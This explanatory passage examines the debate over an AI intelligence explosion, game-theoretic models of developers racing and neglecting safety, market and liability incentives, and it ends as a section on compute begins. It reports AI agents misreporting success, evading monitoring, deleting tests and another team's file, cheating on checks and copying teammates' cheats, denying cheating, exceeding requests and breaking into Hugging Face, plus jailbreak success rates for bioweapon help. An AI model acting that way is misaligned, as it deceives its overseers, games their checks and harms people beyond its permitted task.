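In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam bases his doubts on data about the AI industry. Naam, a technology writer who foresaw the boom in solar power, is usually an optimist. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

Yudkowsky's reactor analogy illustrates this. If the loop has only a tenth to a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself, each gain leads to another a tenth to a fifth as large. Together, the later gains add just 11% to 25% to the first one.

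Naam argues that developers have needed exponentially more resources to keep up the pace, that ideas are getting harder to find, and that impressive AI statistics hide sharply diminishing returns. Proponents can accept much of this, since Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r already account for the rapid growth in research effort. The disagreement is therefore probably more about whether the money bought labor or chips than about whether progress has become expensive. The distinction matters because automation could multiply the labor almost at once, but not the chips.

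Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration when he wrote in September 2026. In November, the evaluator METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. That is not runaway acceleration, but it is hard to reconcile with a feedback loop as weak as Naam's estimate implies. Naam had acknowledged that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and had asked for better data.

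### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader skeptical argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a technology's effects depend on how quickly people and institutions adapt to it, which usually takes decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) corrects readers who took "normal" to mean mundane.

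Narayanan's view of self-improvement has shifted a little. In earlier remarks that O'Reilly published, he did not expect it to be an exception to the usual slow pattern. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk, Narayanan (2026) allowed that the framework holds only until a discontinuity breaks it, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. He still doubts that it would lead automatically to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks are outside the developer's computers. Medical treatments need clinical trials that often involve thousands of people and last ten to fifteen years. No intelligence could predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because the atmosphere is chaotic.

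These are good reasons to expect AI to change medicine slowly, but weaker reasons to expect slow progress in AI, since a developer can improve its models while the trials are still running. A related argument does apply to the models themselves. As Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an AI that drives cars or books travel has to fail in real conditions before it can learn from its failures. That takes time, and people may not want the AI tested on them. But AI research mostly takes place on computers, so this would limit the range of things a self-improving AI was good at more than it would limit its ability to improve itself.

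By September, Narayanan was relying on an argument that does not depend on AI's present weaknesses. He expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, and people to keep the work in between, which is hard to specify but still essential. He cites programming as a precedent. At many companies AI now writes almost all the code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. In the July talk he estimated that coding and debugging make up perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. If that third took no time, the whole job would be only 1.5 times as fast.

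The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, partly agrees. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he accepts that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work. The main reply to Narayanan is that the modern case for an explosion begins at full automation, when AI does the work in between as well. Narayanan's argument is therefore about whether developers will get that far. It is also partly a recommendation, because he wants people to stay in the process so that they remain in control, and he thinks regulators should focus on any loop that runs without them.

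He also argued in July that language models seemed nowhere close to the great leaps of human science, in which someone connects fields that had looked unrelated. That argument has dated quickly, and creativity in mathematics is no longer a safe example of what AI cannot do. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

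Narayanan's distinction between work that is easy to check and work that is not has held up better. A computer can check a proof, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing. His team's experiments found that AI agents lacked judgment in open-ended research, although he now gives this finding little weight because developers may soon fix the problem.

### Three different conclusions

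Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. Skepticism also combines the two. "There will be no explosion" can mean that progress won't accelerate, or that it will accelerate only a little. Other skeptical arguments show only that a fast acceleration would level off early.

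Naam comes close to arguing that progress won't accelerate when he suggests that developers may need better AI just to maintain today's pace. He still expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, wrote in an introduction to it that the AI of 2040 will look godlike with or without an explosion. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, now doubts that the debate about AI safety should center on whether an explosion will happen.

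AI progress might accelerate only to a limited extent, for example by doubling its pace without speeding up further. Lambert (2026) takes a broadly similar view in *Lossy self-improvement*. He thinks self-improvement is real and expects at least a year of rapid progress, but no fast takeoff. Narayanan's human bottleneck could also produce this outcome, since it would limit the gains from automation without eliminating them.

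In the remaining case, the pace of progress might rise tenfold for a year and then return to today's level. Five years would then bring fourteen years of progress at today's pace, ten of them in the first year. Chan and colleagues' definition counts this as an intelligence explosion, though a brief one. Thorstad's evidence about population, physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas is as compatible with this outcome as with no acceleration. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". A reader could therefore accept his whole argument against expecting machines a thousand times more intelligent than people and still expect years of progress within months.

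Surveys of forecasters do not always separate these outcomes either. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a poll of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) on when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

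These dates suggest that most of the panel did not expect an explosion within a few years, although the institute polled them in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical proofs. The dates would have been later without the condition, which excludes the possibility that AI does not reach the milestone this century. But the milestone covers every such occupation, so AI could take over AI research long before reaching it. The question was also only about the date, so someone who expected decades of steady progress could have given the same answer as someone who expected an explosion in 2045.

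## The case that competition makes developers neglect safety

Developers could neglect safety with or without an intelligence explosion. The argument that competition makes them do so relies on two forces. The first is external harm, the part of a catastrophe that falls on other people, which gives even a monopolist too little reason to be careful. The second is the contest, a developer's incentive to win a prize at a rival's expense, and it is the only one of the two that comes from competition.

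Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of both forces. The models show what self-interested firms would do under given assumptions and use no data on what developers have done, so how far they apply to AI depends on whether those assumptions hold.

### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms race to build the same AI system. The winner gets a prize worth 100 and the loser gets nothing. In a catastrophe, each firm would lose 100 and neither would get the prize. Each firm can be careful or fast, and has to choose without knowing what the other will do.

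| Choices | Chance of winning if there is no catastrophe | Risk of catastrophe | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50% each | 2% | 47 each |
| One fast, one careful | Fast firm 80%, careful firm 20% | 7% | Fast firm 67.4, careful firm 11.6 |
| Both fast | 50% each | 12% | 32 each |

If both firms are careful, for example, each firm's expected payoff is (0.98 × 0.5 × 100) − (0.02 × 100) = 47. The first term is the expected gain from the prize, and the second is the expected loss from a catastrophe.

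If the rival is careful, a firm gets 67.4 by being fast and 47 by being careful. If the rival is fast, it gets 32 by being fast and 11.6 by being careful. Speed is the better choice either way, so both firms choose it. Each gets 32 instead of the 47 it would get if both were careful, and the risk of catastrophe is six times higher. Both firms know the risks exactly and count their own losses in full, so ignorance doesn't explain the result.

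Now suppose that a catastrophe would also cost other people 2,000. The firms' payoffs stay the same, so they still choose speed. That choice leaves the two firms 30 worse off in total and raises the expected loss to everyone else from 40 to 240.

Ending the contest would not make the firms take external harm into account. Suppose they agree to be careful, and then consider a further precaution that would cost them 5 and cut the risk from 2% to 1%. A catastrophe would cost them 300, counting the lost prize, so the precaution is worth only 3 to them and they turn it down. If they also counted the 2,000 in external harm, it would be worth 23. In this example, the contest raises the risk from 2% to 12%, and even cooperating firms would not reduce it to 1% because they ignore the external harm.

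Outsiders can also gain from AI, and a firm that ignores their losses usually ignores their gains too. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a monopolist deciding when to release an AI system that might be unsafe. In the model, the firm's interests match society's if it bears the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit, such as a tenth of each. External harm therefore leads to neglect only when the firm's share of the benefit is larger than its share of the harm. That seems likely for a catastrophe, since a company can't pay out more than it owns, but it is less obvious for everyday faults.

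The race in the example depends on the gap between winning and losing. If the winner got 60 and the loser 40, each firm would do better by being careful, whatever its rival did. Speed becomes the better choice once the winner's share passes about 63, so firms can have reason to race even if the winner doesn't take everything and nobody expects an intelligence explosion. Choi and colleagues give several reasons why an early lead in AI might be worth a lot. Users supply data that help improve the model, customers find it hard to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits, and a developer with a better internal model can build the next one faster.

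### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), allows any number of teams. Each team is given a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so if a team wins with a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

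A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose every team has the same safety level and one considers cutting its own by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. On the other side, its AI is now one percentage point likelier to cause a disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n when there are n teams. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

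s = μ/(e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

Safety falls as the number of teams grows, because each team's precautions are less likely to be the ones that matter. It also falls as enmity between teams grows, because losing is worse for them. A higher μ increases safety, because a team gains little by skimping on precautions when differences in ability mostly decide who wins.

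Knowing more about capabilities usually increases the danger. A team that knows its own capability is low will take more risks to make up for it. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut its precautions until the second team has nothing to gain by undercutting it. Its safety level is then its lead divided by the enmity, e, so a larger lead lets it be more careful. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

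Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

There are exceptions. When capability matters little (low μ) and enmity (e) is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

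The danger arises in the model because its definition of the score assumes that every bit of safety slows a team down. But a developer whose customers wanted reliable AI systems might gain ground by making its systems safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), for instance, describes a market in which competition among the firms that buy an AI system generally leads to more investment in its safety.

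High enmity is also a strong assumption. Few people would consider a rival company's success as bad as human extinction. But for a profit-seeking company facing a smaller disaster, an enmity near 1 isn't absurd, because its shareholders lose what they invested and nothing more, whether a disaster or a rival bankrupts the company.

### Safety as a collective action problem

Many industries are competitive without being especially dangerous, so competition alone can't explain neglect of safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, compares AI with pharmaceuticals, where being first to market is also valuable. Its most plausible explanation for drug companies' greater caution is that regulation, liability and market pressure make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

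They expect these restraints to be weaker for AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a complex model is, so they won't pay the right premium for a safer one. Regulators and developers have the same difficulty, and an overconfident developer may release a dangerous system. A developer can also move to another country to escape strict rules. Competition adds to the problem because a company that spends less on safety to move faster improves its own position in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut back too.

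Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to do better by not cooperating. They believe that many AI companies would prefer to take less risk if their rivals did the same. For two companies, they express the condition for being careful as

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

- p is the probability that the rival will be careful.
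- a is the company's payoff if both are careful.
- b is its payoff if it is careful and the rival is not.
- c is its payoff if the rival is careful and it is not.
- d is its payoff if neither is careful.

In the two-firm example, a, b, c and d are 47, 11.6, 67.4 and 32. The expected payoff from racing is 20.4 higher than from being careful whatever the value of p, so a firm would race even if it trusted its rival completely. If a regulator fined any firm that raced against a careful one, lowering c to 40, each firm would be careful if it were more than about 74% sure that the other would be. Trust can therefore affect a firm's choice only after something else has reduced the gain from racing against a careful rival. Raising a or b, or lowering d, would also make being careful more attractive.

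Modeling the race as a single choice between caution and speed probably makes the problem look harder than it is. Real developers release many models, so they can build trust and retaliate against a rival that neglects safety. Askell and colleagues accept this, but warn that very rapid progress would make a race more like a single round. They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they consider a useful worst case rather than a realistic description.

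Their conclusion holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They admit that AI may not offer one, because latecomers in many markets do better by copying the pioneer and learning from its mistakes. Choi and colleagues include both possibilities in a model of two firms that can each release an AI system at once or test it privately first. If one firm releases an unsafe system, the other learns something about the safety of its own, since both use similar methods. When private testing is poor, each firm may wait for the other to go first, even though the two would earn more in total by both releasing early. For a given first-mover advantage, the firms release too soon when the risk is fairly low and hold back when it is higher, and neither releases early when it is high enough.

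### Racing for a prize with negative value

Askell and colleagues suggest that a race could erode safety until winning was barely worth it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that firms may keep racing even after the value of success has become negative. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks.

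In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that harms every firm, including those that stayed out of the race. Putting more resources into safety only delays a lone firm, but it can make a firm with rivals lose the race. As more firms enter, each therefore puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk of doom rises. Once the number of firms reaches a critical level, the expected harm from reaching AGI exceeds the expected gain.

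A firm may race to build AGI even if it would prefer that nobody built it. Suppose the winner would gain 100 if AGI turned out safe, every firm would lose 300 if it led to doom, and the risk of doom is 30% whoever builds it. Winning is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20, which is worse than the 0 each firm would get if nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that loses the race can expect −90, because it faces the same risk without the prize. Since −20 is better than −90, the firm tries to win. Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

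Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also ask what happens when the same resources are split among more firms. Suppose, with made-up percentages, that an industry has 1,000 units of money, staff and compute. Two firms with 500 units each might put 60% into speed and the rest into safety, while ten firms with 100 units each might put 80% into speed. The total put into speed rises from 600 units to 800, and the amount each firm puts into safety falls from 200 units to 20. Unless the firms share their research, the winner's AI benefits from only 20 units of safety work.

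Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, they put enough of the extra resources into safety to make AGI safer when it arrives. With more firms than that, the extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A government that rationed compute in an industry with only a few developers could therefore delay AGI but increase the risk of doom.

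The model is less bleak than the two-firm example in one respect. If a firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals slow down too, and all may be better off. Firms in the model can adjust their speed by degrees, whereas those in the two-firm example have only two options, and the faster one is always better for them. The model could also explain why some developers' leaders call for regulation while spending billions on the race, since rules for everyone would relieve the pressure. But those calls are weak evidence for the model, because a developer might also want rules that burden its smaller competitors.

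The willingness to race at a loss comes from the assumption that a firm can't escape the catastrophe by staying out. If the catastrophe cost each firm 3,000 instead of 300 in the calculation above, winning would be worth −830 and losing −900. The gap would still be 70, because both figures include the same expected loss. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the cancellation effect and concludes that even an enormous shared danger would not deter firms once a race had begun.

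The cancellation is complete only if a firm's restraint does not reduce the risk. In the two-firm example, each firm that chooses speed adds five percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, so both would be careful if a catastrophe cost each of them more than about five times the prize. Tan notes that cooperation was stable in an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon when the cost of a disaster exceeded the first-mover advantage, but explains that their model covers the period before a race begins. Tan's description fits a developer that thinks its rivals will soon build the same system regardless, but not one whose rivals would slow down along with it.

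The claim that more competitors mean more danger also depends on how the catastrophe happens. Polborn (2025) reached the opposite result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, a year before co-writing *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In the earlier model, each firm decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and the most reckless firm determines the risk for everyone. A firm that is more careful than the most reckless one lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all firms end up equally reckless.

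With many firms in the race, however, one firm is less likely to change who wins by slightly loosening its restrictions. The benefit of loosening them is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of firms. This fraction is 0.25 for two firms, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. If the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, the race is therefore most dangerous with two firms, and Polborn finds that a single developer would be more careful than two. Breaking up a large AI company could make the industry safer or more dangerous, depending on which model is more accurate.

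### Market failures

In the *International AI Safety Report*, a summary of research for governments that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) argue more cautiously that companies may have too little incentive to reduce risk. This is a much weaker conclusion than that firms will race toward disaster, and they reach it without assuming a finishing line or a winner who takes most of the prize.

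The first market failure they describe is external harm. If someone uses an AI system to make a sexual image of a person without consent, the victim suffers and the developer may lose nothing. Companies have even less reason to prevent harms that are spread over many people, appear years later or are hard to trace.

Bengio and colleagues also write that a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. They note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but find little evidence on how well these work in the long term. They add that governments face a similar choice when they see AI as important to their economy or security and doubt that other countries will hold back. This competition between governments would remain even if no company sought a profit.

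Liability could make developers take into account more of the harm they cause to others, but Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing law can do this. One company may develop a model, another build an application with it and a third deploy the application. A person who sues may have to show which design choice caused the harm, but developers don't publish full information about how they manage risks. AI agents that act with little human supervision make it even harder to decide who is responsible.

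## The case that the market rewards safety

Defenders of the market argue that customers are better off with a safer AI model and will pay for it, so competition for customers gives developers a reason to be careful. They reject the assumption, made in most models of an AI race, that a developer that takes precautions falls behind and gets nothing in return.

### What customers pay for

A company that lets an AI agent work on its code wants the agent to follow instructions, report its work honestly and keep data private, but agents sometimes fail to do so. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misreported success in about 2% of them, and severe evasion of monitoring in about as many. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it couldn't get to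 work. At these rates, a team that ran a hundred sessions a week would have about two severe cases of each kind every week.

Customers notice such faults and complain about them. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users have described in public posts. Nobody has verified them. An AI classifier rated 79% as negligible or minor and 121 incidents as severe. Most of Anthropic's customers have no long contract, so a business whose agent deletes files can switch to a rival the same day. That gives the company a reason to hurry, but also a reason to fix faults.

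Incidents can also lead to regulation. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, told Axios that evidence of chatbots harming children had united American politicians who agree on little else (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*). He expects laws that require developers to test for such harm, and thinks wider testing requirements could follow. A developer that wants to avoid those laws has a reason to prevent the incidents, although it could also lobby against the laws, as Tegmark says AI companies have done for years.

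### Why firms that build on a model want it safe

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, published in October 2026, turns part of this argument into a mathematical model. One developer sells access to its AI model to several competing firms. In the paper's example, these are travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Events happen in this order:

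1. The developer decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency negotiates a fee with the developer.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

An agency's cost of serving a customer is

c = a + b/N^β

- a is the cost with a perfectly trained model.
- b measures how much accidents add to the cost when the model has had little safety training.
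- N is the total amount of useful safety training, from the developer and the agency together.
- β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as training increases. If β is 1, doubling N halves the cost of accidents.

Each agency adds training until further training would cost more than it saved. The safer the model is when it arrives, the less the agency has to spend, so the more it will pay for access. The developer can therefore profit from safety even if accidents never cost it anything directly. The developer also has an advantage over the agencies, because a single round of its training benefits all of them.

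Competition gives the agencies a further reason to invest in safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Some of its gain is their loss, so competing agencies invest more in safety than they would if they maximized their combined profit. The paper's formulas give the following targets for N when β is 1 and the agencies offer very similar services (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), with the target for two competing agencies set at 100.

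| Number of agencies | Target when they compete | Target that maximizes their combined profit |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 100 | 77 |
| Five | 80 | 42 |

The agencies aim for more safety when they compete, but five competing agencies aim for less than two do. Each of the five has fewer customers, so preventing accidents saves it less money. Competition therefore raises safety investment compared with a cartel, but adding competitors can still lower it. With enough agencies, the developer's own training can reverse the decline, because the developer has more customers to charge for that training.

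The developer may still invest too little. Suppose that extra training would cost it $6 million and save the agencies $10 million in total. If it can capture only half of the saving through higher fees, it would lose $1 million, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be willing to split the cost, but each negotiates alone.

In the main model, the developer's customers compete with each other. An appendix sketches a market with several developers and suggests that their rivalry would lower fees but leave safety investment unchanged. The paper therefore does not support the idea that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic makes either safer. It also covers only everyday errors, not catastrophes.

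### Waiting for a rival to take the first risk

Developers don't always gain by being first. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms can release their AI systems now or test them first. They may wait too long or rush, depending on the model's parameters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that both systems are safe and a 50% chance that neither is. If the systems are safe, the market yields a profit of 100 in each of two periods. If they are unsafe, whoever releases first bears a loss and withdraws the system, and the rival learns not to release its own.

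In the first row of the table, the loss is 170, private tests reveal nothing, and a firm that releases alone keeps 60% of the market when its rival joins later. In the second row, the loss is 120, tests are perfect, and the early firm keeps 90%.

| Expected profit | Both release now | Only one releases now | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger loss, useless tests | 7.5 each | −5 for the early firm, 20 for the other | 0 each |
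| Smaller loss, perfect tests | 20 each | 35 for the early firm, 5 for the other | 25 each |

In the first row, each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so neither releases, although they would earn a combined 15 if both did. In the second row, each does better by releasing now, so both skip a test that would have left them better off. In some other cases, each firm would wait if it expected its rival to wait, and rushes only because it expects the rival to rush. Choi and colleagues attribute such races to fear of missing out.

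The caution in the first row depends on the size of the loss. If the firms had to pay for only half of it, 85 instead of 170, both would release immediately. Waiting also does little for the public if one firm eventually releases first, because the others then learn about the danger from the harm it causes.

### Anthropic's "race to the top"

A careful developer might also change how its rivals behave. Anthropic lists a "race to the top" on safety among its company values, and says it wants developers to have to compete to build the safest systems. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied the development and release of more dangerous models to stronger safeguards, so Anthropic had to solve safety problems before it could sell its next product. Anthropic hoped that if every leading developer adopted such a rule, they would compete to solve those problems.

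Rivals did publish similar policies. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Like Anthropic's policy, both set thresholds for dangerous abilities and link them to safeguards. The order of events fits Anthropic's account, but governments were pressing for the same thing. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. Anthropic probably influenced the form of its rivals' policies, but it is harder to say whether they would have published any without its example.

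Developers can also copy a competitor's safety policy more easily than they can practice the restraint it calls for. In early 2026, Anthropic itself narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model. The company's rapid growth does not show that customers reward its caution, because its models are also among the most capable.

A dispute with the Pentagon at about the same time is better evidence of what customers think. According to Axios, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Over the following days, Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts.

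The public therefore seems to have rewarded a developer for a restriction that mostly protected other people. But downloads are not sales, and about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. The refusal was front-page news and easy to understand, whereas few people would hear about an extra month of testing. The military also soon had another supplier, so Anthropic's refusal may have changed who sold the models more than how the military used AI.

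### What the cheating rates show

Some evidence on market discipline comes from "reward hacking", in which an AI agent passes a check without doing the job. Business customers have every reason to dislike this fault. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes the share of runs in which agents from 20 models cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test, which uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

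| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from a report on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

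The seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete fiercely with each other. This is good evidence against the idea that competition drives every developer to neglect every kind of safety. But developers also sell models that cheat in more than half of the runs, so the market hasn't forced cheating down across the industry. Some buyers may knowingly accept a worse model because it is cheap or fast. Others may not have known how often the models cheat, since most public data on AI safety come from the developers' own tests, as InternetUA points out. Developers trained all these models before the tracker existed, so a better test will be whether the worst performers improve or lose customers now that buyers can compare them.

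Commercial incentives can't explain the whole spread, because Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded from its own tests that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, not only on how capable the model is. According to a Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs on AISI's cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's two models cheated less than OpenAI's three, the reverse of Gray Swan's ranking, although AISI tested older models on different tasks. The true rates may be higher, because the software AISI used to detect cheating may miss some cases, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

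A low score may also be a poor guide for a buyer to how agents behave in a team. In a series of experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents which rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents copied it, and most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. A company that runs hundreds of agents together could therefore choose the model with the best individual score and still have a serious problem with cheating.

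### Safety that buyers don't pay for

Customers can reward only the safety they can observe. In the collection of user complaints, 43% of the reports involve agents that did more than the user asked, while about 1% involve tampering with tests and 0.4% involve hidden backdoors. The low figures may mean that hidden faults are rare or that users seldom find them. AISI found that models did not always admit to cheating when researchers asked, so customers can't rely on asking the agent.

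Better information would not solve the problem if the harm falls on someone other than the customer. An engineering firm gains almost nothing from a model that refuses to help terrorists make biological weapons, and loses a little whenever the model mistakes an innocent question for a dangerous one. In July 2026, OpenAI's runaway agents broke into Hugging Face, which had not bought them. OpenAI was still testing the agents, so customers had no chance to choose a safer product.

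Defenders of the market can reply that safety for customers overlaps with safety for everyone else. An Anthropic study in August 2026 found that models which learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A developer that reduces cheating to please its customers may therefore also make its models less dangerous to other people. The overlap is only partial, because a model that obeyed a customer who wanted a weapon would be safe for that customer but not for others.

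Developers also provide some protection that customers have little reason to demand. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to get around a model's safeguards obtained help with biological weapons only 2.9% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Fear of regulation, concern for reputation or the convictions of staff could explain this effort. The protection may not be enough, however. At 2.9%, an attacker who made 24 independent attempts would have a better than even chance of at least one success, unless the developer noticed and closed the account.

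### Liability and insurance

Courts can make a developer pay for harm that the market would not penalize. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death, and OpenAI denies responsibility. Other families have since brought similar suits.

Such suits give every developer a reason to protect its users. Most of the alleged victims used the product themselves, and their families can name the company they hold responsible. Which company in the supply chain is legally liable matters less. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that moving part of the existing liability from the travel agencies to the developer would leave safety investment unchanged, because the developer would charge higher fees. Liability for harm that nobody currently pays for would usually increase investment,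 unless it reduced profits so much that the companies cut back.

Liability works much less well for a disaster that would bankrupt the company. Suppose a developer is worth $10 billion and there is a 2% chance that its AI will cause $200 billion of damage. A $300 million precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected damage by $2 billion, so it would be worthwhile for society. But the owners can't lose more than the $10 billion their company is worth, so the precaution would save them only $100 million in expected losses, and they turn it down. They would make the same choice if the damage were $2 trillion. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". A richer developer has more to lose, but no company is rich enough to pay for the worst disasters that people fear from AI, and courts could not enforce liability after human extinction.

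Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that compulsory insurance could correct part of this. Suppose the law required the same developer to buy $30 billion of cover. At a 2% risk, a fair premium would be $600 million. If the insurer could verify the precaution, it would lower the premium to $300 million. The owners would also save $100 million on their own expected losses, so the precaution would now be worth $400 million to them, and they would take it. The insurance would have to be compulsory because a company has little reason to pay for cover against losses it would escape through bankruptcy.

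Insurance can also make companies more careless, because someone else pays for the damage. Whether it reduces harm overall depends on how well the insurer can judge and monitor the risk. Trout acknowledges that insurers in other industries have sometimes set premiums too low to win business, or encouraged box-checking. He recommends a specialized insurer that would cover a few large developers only for catastrophes, and that they would preferably own jointly. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

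Even a well-run insurer can cover only as much as it can pay. In the example, a $1 billion precaution would be worth taking for society, but the developer would still refuse it, because most of the $200 billion in damage would fall on neither the developer nor its insurer.

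## Whether limited computing power and slow experiments would stop an explosion

The model of the feedback loop counts only labor as research input, but AI researchers also need compute. They usually test an idea by training a model with it and comparing the result with a model trained without it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10%. Full automation could multiply the number of researchers more than a thousandfold, but they would all have to share the same chips.

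### How well labor can replace compute

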